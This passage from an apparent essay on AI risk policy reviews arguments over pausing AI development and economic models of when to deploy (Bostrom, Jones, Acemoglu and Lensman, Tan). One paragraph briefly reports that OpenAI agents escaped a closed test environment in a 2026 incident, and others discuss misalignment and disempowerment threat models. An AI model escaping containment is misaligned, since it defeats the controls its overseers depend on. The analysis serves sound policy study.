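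Cowen called the reply a "gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored his critical point that AI is coming anyway, as well as the problem of China and Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assign probabilities and "risk" for cases where somebody can. Cowen added that people may be unable to make AI safer until it has progressed further, which resembles Pachocki's view that safety research depends on better models. Cowen has some grounds for complaint, because Alexander's long quotation from his post leaves out the paragraphs about why standing still is impossible, and the post's conclusion depends on them.

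The charge of fallacy does fit Cowen's claim that extinction is a "distant possibility". If nobody can foresee the future of AI, nobody can say that extinction is distant. His case for taking the plunge is different because it rests on predictions that rivals will not stop, that governments will not stop them, and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. These predictions may be right, but he says no one can make such forecasts about a radical new technology. Knightian uncertainty doesn't favour his side either, because Gardiner's conditions for maximin start from the same lack of probabilities and lead to caution.

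*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, on Leopold Aschenbrenner's blog For Our Posterity, adds that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress was unpredictable, whereas the people who predicted it correctly are now the ones worried about controlling AI. Their record is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust them about catastrophe, since nobody has a record of predicting one.

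### What delay costs

A stronger argument for carrying on is that delay is sure to do harm, while the danger from AI is speculative. Patients die while they wait for treatments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to measure this harm, which "Mathematical models of when to wait" discusses. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adds loss of freedom to the harms. He believes that people worried about AI are too ready to give the state more power to counter a risk that is far from certain.

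The benefits that would be lost to restrictions are less certain than this argument suggests. Nobody knows which treatments the next model would speed up, or by how much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, oppose restrictions on AI, but they write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that there is no reliable way to quantify these lost benefits. So both the benefits and the risks of carrying on are uncertain, although we have far more experience of the benefits, since earlier technologies have brought large ones many times.

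Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could find out. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that nobody can observe yet. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, as speculative in the same way as the asteroid risk.

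If they are right, the case for waiting gets stronger. Suppose a planned system has a 2% chance of being catastrophic and a 98% chance of being harmless, and a year of research would reveal which. A developer who waits avoids the whole risk, so r in the break-even condition is 1. If the 2% instead reflects future events that no research could foresee, the year of research doesn't reduce the risk, and r is 0. Astronomers responded to YR4 by pointing more telescopes at it. The comparison fails only if research on misalignment would take far longer than measuring an orbit, or would need the systems in dispute, and both are quite possible.

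### Whether the probabilities are any use

Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized the probability estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the essay Tokson was answering. They argue that forecasters can justify a probability in only a few ways. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI to count. Scientists estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining records of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of general forecasting, gave 0.38%, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

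A good record in other subjects doesn't help much, because someone who exaggerated every rare danger could still have an excellent one. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% but is otherwise perfect would differ from a perfect forecaster on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, the gap between their average scores would be of the order of 0.01 squared, or one in ten thousand. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the square of its inverse, so telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

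The opposite error shows up quickly. A forecaster who says "one in a million" about events that really happen 1% of the time will probably be caught within a few hundred forecasts, and her logarithmic score will be much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who are unsure have an incentive to aim high. They say little about why forecasters might aim low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. Premise 4 of the argument for recklessness put the burden on developers instead. Better forecasting could not settle this disagreement, because it is about fairness and liberty.

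Their conclusion is sound for expensive policies but much less so for cheap ones. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction. It is worth up to 0.19% of the loss from extinction by the superforecasters' median, and up to 1.5% by the AI experts' median. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the measure is worthwhile on both if it costs less than 0.19% of that loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to make the risk worse. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), asked how they could be so confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if uncertainty applies in both directions. He also asked whether good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

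### Slow adoption and resilience

Their other argument does not depend on probabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use the products. The last step is slow. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

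Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

If AI spreads over decades, people have time to adapt to it, as they adapted to cars by introducing speed limits and road-safety campaigns. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience (making society better at absorbing harm) to nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI). Nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control of powerful AI, and a leaked model would expose everyone at once.

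*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that slow adoption does not hold back attackers. A criminal doesn't need to reorganise a factory before using AI to break into a hospital's computers. For deliberate misuse, the paper's case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they had fuller access to their own systems, though for a period in the early internet fifteen-year-olds could take down leading websites. The paper adds that restrictions on AI would delay attackers by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

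A delay of a few months might help a good deal if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they admit that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. Defences that nobody has built cannot reduce the danger from a model released this month, so resilience is a better reason to go ahead later than to go ahead now. Resilience also does not address the risk of extinction, because a society must survive a shock to adapt to it.

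### False alarms and GPT-2

Those who favour carrying on also point out that people have raised false alarms about AI before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It could write passable paragraphs on most subjects, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had found "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

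The delay did little harm. Researchers went without the full model for some months, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The delay also did little to contain the model, since two computer scientists built and released their own copy in August for roughly $50,000 worth of computing. But outside researchers used the time to study how extremists might adapt the model and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment, and it was reasonable as practice for handling more dangerous models.

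Such false alarms count heavily against later warnings only if the person giving them claimed to be nearly certain. Alexander describes the general pattern in a passage that a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten. People worried about models trained with 10²³ calculations, which turned out to be safe, then about models trained with ten times as many, which were safe too. Suppose someone has warned five times and each time put the chance of danger at 10%. Even if she is right about the odds, all five warnings will prove false 59% of the time. If the real chance is only 1%, they will prove false 95% of the time. Five false alarms therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1. The safety of early models is also weak evidence about later ones when each model is more capable than the last.

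If a precaution prevents a loss a hundred times greater than the burden it imposes, it is worth taking at every alarm as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is true. But false alarms can still do harm, because people may stop heeding them long before the hundredth.

### Early dates and the missing fire alarm

Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive includes the possibility that it will arrive soon. Suppose someone thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it arrives within three years is then about 10%, and within five years about 16%. Putting these figures close to zero would require good reason to think that early arrival is nearly impossible, and someone who says that nobody can predict the date has no such reason. Actual forecasts are covered in "Forecasts of when AI will match people".

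The chance that very powerful AI arrives early matters most for preparations that take a long time. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee such AI, so they cannot wait until it exists to begin. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. These arguments show that a distant best guess is no reason to delay preparation, though they don't show that developers should stop.

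In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against carrying on until the danger is plain and then acting. He begins with a 1960s experiment in which smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When a student was alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave the building without looking foolish. He expects no equivalent for AI, because he thinks experts will keep disagreeing about what each advance means until it is very late.

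Even the people building a technology may not know how close it is. Yudkowsky notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years. They flew two years later. The example is selective, since inventors are often wrong in the other direction. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The two cases suggest that insiders' predictions are a poor guide to when a technology will arrive, since they can be too early or too late.

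Capability thresholds are an attempt to agree on a warning signal before it appears. So far, this has gone partly as Yudkowsky feared. Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether its models had crossed one threshold, while OpenAI accepted that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed another and released it with stronger safeguards. Yudkowsky's argument was about whether people would agree on the signal, but they also need to agree on how to respond to it.

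### The evidence dilemma

AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly. Policymakers therefore risk either acting too early or waiting too long, a problem Bengio and colleagues describe as the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is real, but treating acting and waiting as the only options exaggerates it.

Governments can wait for more evidence before acting on some kinds of harm than on others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that help for displaced workers can follow observed job losses, whereas security measures should respond to what new models can do, even if nobody has used them that way yet. They also propose setting triggers in advance. For example, if AI systems carried out more than half of AI research, planners would have to give up assumptions that depend on long timelines. Setting a trigger in advance stops a government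 from changing the standard of proof each time new evidence arrives, though the government must still decide what to do.

Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if someone is collecting it. Governments can also make that evidence arrive sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the value of restrictions but want more monitoring of how people use AI and more research on how attackers use it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty has important limits and that some incidents may go unreported.

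### What the events of 2026 changed

Some of the dangers have become harder to call speculative. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. They also argued that a system with poor judgment would fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it in important ones. The agents did fail in a test, as the argument predicts, but the failure reached the outside world. Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 could help people make known biological weapons also weakens the claim that dangerous abilities are far off. None of this has caused a catastrophe, and a system that sets out to disempower humanity remains speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

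Cowen's prediction that Washington would leave AI alone also now looks doubtful. In 2023 he saw "remarkably little panic" there and did not expect that to change. The commentator Anton Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that by 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on models that anyone can download. Leicht expects dangers now confined to the leading companies to reach ordinary computers eventually unless someone intervenes. Cowen also claimed that rivals would carry on if America stopped. That claim does not depend on his prediction about Washington, and "Mathematical models of when to wait" examines it. A case for caution in 2026 does not show that Cowen was wrong to oppose a pause in 2023. Amodei also thinks a pause then would have made little sense.

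The objection to probabilities still holds, because nothing that happened in 2026 has given forecasters past cases from which to estimate the chance of extinction. The claim about slow economic change has also held up well. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepts it for the economy so far, and notes that employment and wages are rising even for radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects the main effects to take decades.

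Narayanan has become more guarded about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help. In earlier remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he said that it would follow the same pattern of slow change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, though he still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR estimates that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research inside Anthropic, so recursive self-improvement is now likely enough that a decision about the next model should take it into account. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November that they were founding a research organisation, and they list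 the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence.

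## Mathematical models of when to wait

The break-even condition applies to one developer choosing between going ahead now and waiting for a fixed period. Economists and philosophers have worked out how the best choice changes when the developer can choose how long to wait, learns something while waiting, or has a rival.

### Waiting while people die

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom asks what launch date would be best for those people, leaving out future generations.

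His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would permanently face the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, which here comes to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

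(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The general condition also allows for the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400 in the example), and q0 and q1 are the value of a year of life before and after it. Making life twice as good after launch raises the limit only from 97% to 98.6%. The assumption about ageing matters much more. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

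Few people would insist on launching now or never, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year. Let s be −ln(1 − g), which is the same rate expressed continuously. Rearranging his formula shows that life expectancy is longest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

Until then, a year of research does more for people's chances of a long life than a year of ordinary deaths takes away. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. The formula then gives these results:

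| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it only from 50% to 49.5%, while about 2.5% of the population dies. At 90% a year, researchers finish most of the work within two years, so waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest at rates in between. If research achieves nothing, as in the twelve-month pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, s is zero and the formula gives 97% again. It is then best to launch at once if the risk is below that level and never to launch if it is above.

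Bostrom finds that other assumptions shift these results without overturning the basic pattern, though some individual shifts are very large. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait at 1% progress rises from nothing to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait drops back to nothing. At 5% progress, the first change lengthens the wait from 9 years to 15, and adding the second shortens it to 6.

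Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, so a more elaborate model has two stages. In the first, developers work towards a capable enough system, and in the second, they have that system and can delay using it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest early in the second stage, when researchers can test the real system and have it help them. He supposes that very rapid progress might last weeks or months, fast progress about another year, and slower progress several years after that. The best pause is then often a few months or a few years, and it can be worth hurrying through the first stage to reach the second.

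This advice shares Pachocki's premise that safety research depends on having capable models. If the work that matters is instead developing a theory of how models generalize, or building institutions that take decades to establish, hurrying to the second stage leaves less time for it. Developers would also have to stop just when their product had become most valuable.

### People the averages leave out

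The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's policy conclusions reckless. One of his complaints is that Bostrom counts only people now alive. This matters a lot in the case with 5% progress, where waiting 8.8 years gives living people a life expectancy of 774 years, with a 32% risk of extinction at launch. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to under 4% but lower their life expectancy to 414 years, because most of them would be dead by then. Someone willing to give up a tenth of the 774 years for the sake of later generations would wait about 22 years and launch at a 16% risk.

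Bostrom openly restricts his question to the interests of existing people, and he notes that his own 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count. When readers objected, he replied that he considers existing people's interests only one part of a more plausible view, and that governments mostly act on something even narrower. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the paper's opening claim that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, because surgery does not put the patient's possible descendants at risk.

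Another objection is that an average doesn't show how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes in a footnote that x can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Critics point out that hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, and that the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. He is right about the simple model, but his later models also add up individuals' prospects, so they leave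 out what is especially bad about everyone dying together.

People alive today would also differ on the best time to launch, which averages obscure. In the case with 5% progress, someone who expects eight more years of life would do best to launch at any risk below about 70%, while someone who expects sixty more should wait about 15 years, until the risk falls to 23%. Bostrom discusses such conflicts at length and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch.

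Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's welfare but ignores most of what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. This omission weakens Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent.

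Bostrom says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less scrupulous developers, or a short pause could become a permanent ban. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, even if his critics are right about whose interests count.

### What growth is worth

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) begins instead by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer.

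In his first model, running a powerful AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year and the value of a year of life at about $250,000, which is roughly six times as much. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have less use for another dollar and more to lose by dying. Society should run the AI until

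value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should stop when the multiple has risen from six to ten. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

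When γ is 1, the multiple rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise it by four. This takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached about one in three. When γ is 2, the multiple equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches ten when c is about 1.57. Society then runs the AI for only four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is 5, which is below today's multiple of six, so society should not run the AI at all.

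Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start and gives the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life, so even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk. Halving the death rate justifies far more because it gives people more years of life, which is what extinction would take away. Justifying a large risk therefore requires showing that AI would help people live much longer. A forecast of rapid economic growth is not enough unless γ is close to 1, and Jones finds the results for that case unappealing.

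Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect the death rate, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future people, but counting them would not always lead to more caution in Jones's model. Jones, like Bostrom, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

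Jones's model does not include the option of waiting for a safer AI. Tom Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, but later found that an error in his code had kept it from finding the best choices. With the corrected code, a pause is best for some values of the inputs.

### Waiting to learn

Bostrom's basic timing model has the risk fall smoothly, but a developer may instead discover that a particular system is safe or dangerous. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why the prospect of such a discovery matters when a choice cannot be undone. A government can put off building a dam in a wild valley, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has an additional benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Economists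 call this option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. A safe system brings benefits of 10 in the first year and 100 in all later years together. A dangerous one causes an irreversible loss of 500. A developer has three options:

- Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 500 = 49.
- Waiting a year, learning nothing and then deploying is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.
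- Waiting a year, learning whether the system is safe and deploying only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The developer should deploy now if it will learn nothing by waiting, and wait if it will learn the truth. Ignoring any loss from delay, the option value is 90 − 40 = 50. Waiting can be worthwhile even with an imperfect test. If delay reduces the benefit of a safe system from 100 to 90, a test that never rejects safe systems makes waiting worthwhile if it catches more than 18% of dangerous ones. False alarms reduce the value of waiting more than one might expect. If a test catches half of all dangerous systems but also rejects a fifth of safe ones, waiting is worth 0.72 × 90 − 0.05 × 500 = 39.8, slightly less than the 40 from deploying now.

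Bostrom also models a developer who tests a system. The developer initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so the average is 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The developer's best plan is a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom stresses that the tests are useful only if decision-makers will act on the results.

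Option value also supports LawAI's advice that governments start building the capacity to oversee AI early. Doing so wastes some resources if AI turns out to be harmless, but a ban would cause a much larger loss.

In the example with three options, the developer had to deploy the system fully or not at all. When people can choose how much of something risky to do, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, 2000) models a society that chooses how much to consume now, knowing that its consumption causes pollution and that it will later learn how harmful the pollution is. Because the society can adapt once it knows, it has less reason to worry about pollution now. But it will also take bigger risks if it learns that the harm is small, which gives it a reason to pollute less now.

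They found that the prospect of learning is guaranteed to warrant more caution now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. With the kind of preferences Jones uses, risk aversion is γ divided by consumption and prudence is γ + 1 divided by consumption. The condition is therefore γ + 1 > 2γ, which holds only when γ is below 1.

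This makes the arguments for caution hard to combine. Jones's model supports caution when γ is 2 or 3, but at those values the prospect of learning more is, by itself, a reason to be less careful now. Irreversibility is a reason to be more careful, and may or may not outweigh that effect. The expectation that we will soon know more is therefore a good reason to delay an all-or-nothing launch, but a doubtful reason to restrict something that developers can easily scale up or down.

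### Spreading a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how AI spreads through an economy while people learn about its risks. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the more damage it will do.

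In their example, the initial chance that a disaster lies ahead is 20%, and if one does, it arrives after 20 years on average. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot give it up after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best course is to begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others at an increasing pace. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

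In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them, while a permanent disaster would lose much more. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, a better technology should spread faster.

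Without regulation, firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also start with the wrong sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

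Acemoglu and Lensman's figures depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster is as likely to appear when few sectors use the technology as when many do. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since a handful of criminals can reveal what a tool makes possible. It is less plausible for the accumulating harm that Vredenburgh describes. If that harm appears only once AI is widely used, we would learn very little from its absence in the early years. They admit that early use might also help people learn, which would justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Their model concerns adoption, so it offers little guidance on whether a developer should train a more capable system.

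### Rivals who fear the same disaster

A developer with a competitor may lose the option of waiting. The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that even a terrible danger won't stop a race to build artificial general intelligence the way fear of retaliation has so far prevented nuclear war, because the disaster would harm both sides no matter which of them caused it.

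His model has two players. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is aligned, wins a prize V. The chance of alignment is π, and if the system is misaligned each player loses D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

- for the leader, π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever π × V is greater than I, however large D is.

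For example, suppose π is 90%, I is 1, D is 100 and V is 5. The leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. They will race for any prize worth more than 1.1, but the leader can expect to gain only if the prize is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the top of this range to 23.3 and leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the range in which both sides race at an expected loss.

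The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following, so it assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. If the rival instead deploys with probability a, waiting has an expected loss of 10 × a and is better if a is below 65%. If D is 1,000, waiting is better unless the rival is at least 96.5% likely to deploy. The size of the disaster therefore does deter a player who sees a reasonable chance that the other will hold back. If each is confident that the other will hold back, neither has any reason to deploy.

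Tan mentions a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He says his result differs because their players have not yet started racing, while his are already in a race. Neither model can be used to determine whether the United States and China, or the leading companies, are past the point where they could believe in each other's restraint. Cowen assumed in 2023 that rivals would not stop. If he was right, Tan's model explains why frightening them further would not help.

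Fear can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one, though at most one side can be right. Suppose a player believes its own system has a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 80%. With D at 100, the player gains an additional 100 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 10 from leading, so it would race even for a worthless prize. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies, including Amodei.

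One remedy is to make the leader pay for the harm it causes. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that holding firms liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. This cannot work for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before launching and forfeit it if they launch without independent safety certification. The penalty would have to be 2 × D to make the leader as cautious as the two players' joint interest requires, and Tan admits that no company or government could afford that. A smaller deposit would still discourage some launches. Even the full penalty reflects only the two players' losses, although most of the people at risk belong to neither side.

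The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 48% of it would have the same effect as the full penalty. Tan also considers inspections that show each side how far the other has got. These would calm the race while both were far from success, but might set off a sprint near the end, when one side could see it was about to lose.

Tan expects that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That follows only if each side is still convinced the other will carry on. A frightening accident could change this belief as well as the estimated risk. In the example, a fall in *a* from 90% to 60% would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

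A developer that is clearly ahead has less need to trust anyone, because it can pause to make its system safer before the next company catches up. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, partly because it ends by itself. He thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and estimates that any lead is only a few months. But he also thinks safety research would achieve most in the first months with a capable system, so even a short lead could be worth using this way.

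### Inputs the models cannot supply

As in the break-even condition, delay is worthwhile in these models only if it changes something, but the change can be in what people know or how a rival behaves, not only in the risk itself. In the two models where developers have interests of their own, one by Acemoglu and Lensman and the other by Tan, competing firms also move earlier than would be best for society.

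The models disagree largely because each leaves out something that another includes. Bostrom's calculations include neither rivals nor future generations. Jones includes future generations, but in his model waiting cannot make AI safer. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output, which is a poor measure of extinction. In Tan's model safety improves with time, but he compares the players' payoffs only at the moment of deployment.

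Even a complete model would need numbers that nobody has. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and with γ at 1 the choice between them decides whether society should run the AI for 40 years or not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. The 40-year schedule based on that figure is a guess if the survey answers are guesses. The share of risk that a year of research removes, r in the break-even condition, is just as uncertain, and raising it from 1% to 5% changes Bostrom's answer from launching at once to waiting almost nine years.

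The models are more useful for showing which unknowns matter most. These include how quickly research makes AI safer, whether AI would greatly extend lives, and whether a rival would stop if given the chance. The date when AI will match people gets far more attention but does not appear in most of the formulas. It matters in Bostrom's two-stage model, where developers should hurry until they have a sufficiently capable system and then slow down. To follow that advice, they would have to recognise such a system once they had built it.

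## Tests of how near AI is to human cognition

Developers can follow Bostrom's advice to hurry and then slow down only if they can tell when a system has become capable enough. Some researchers think AI with human-level general intelligence already exists, while others point to easy questions that the best models still get wrong, and both groups can cite test results.

### The claim that equivalence has arrived

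The best-known argument that machines have caught up with humans is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. Its four authors, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), point out that we infer whether other people understand us from how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They would judge AI in the same way. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary.

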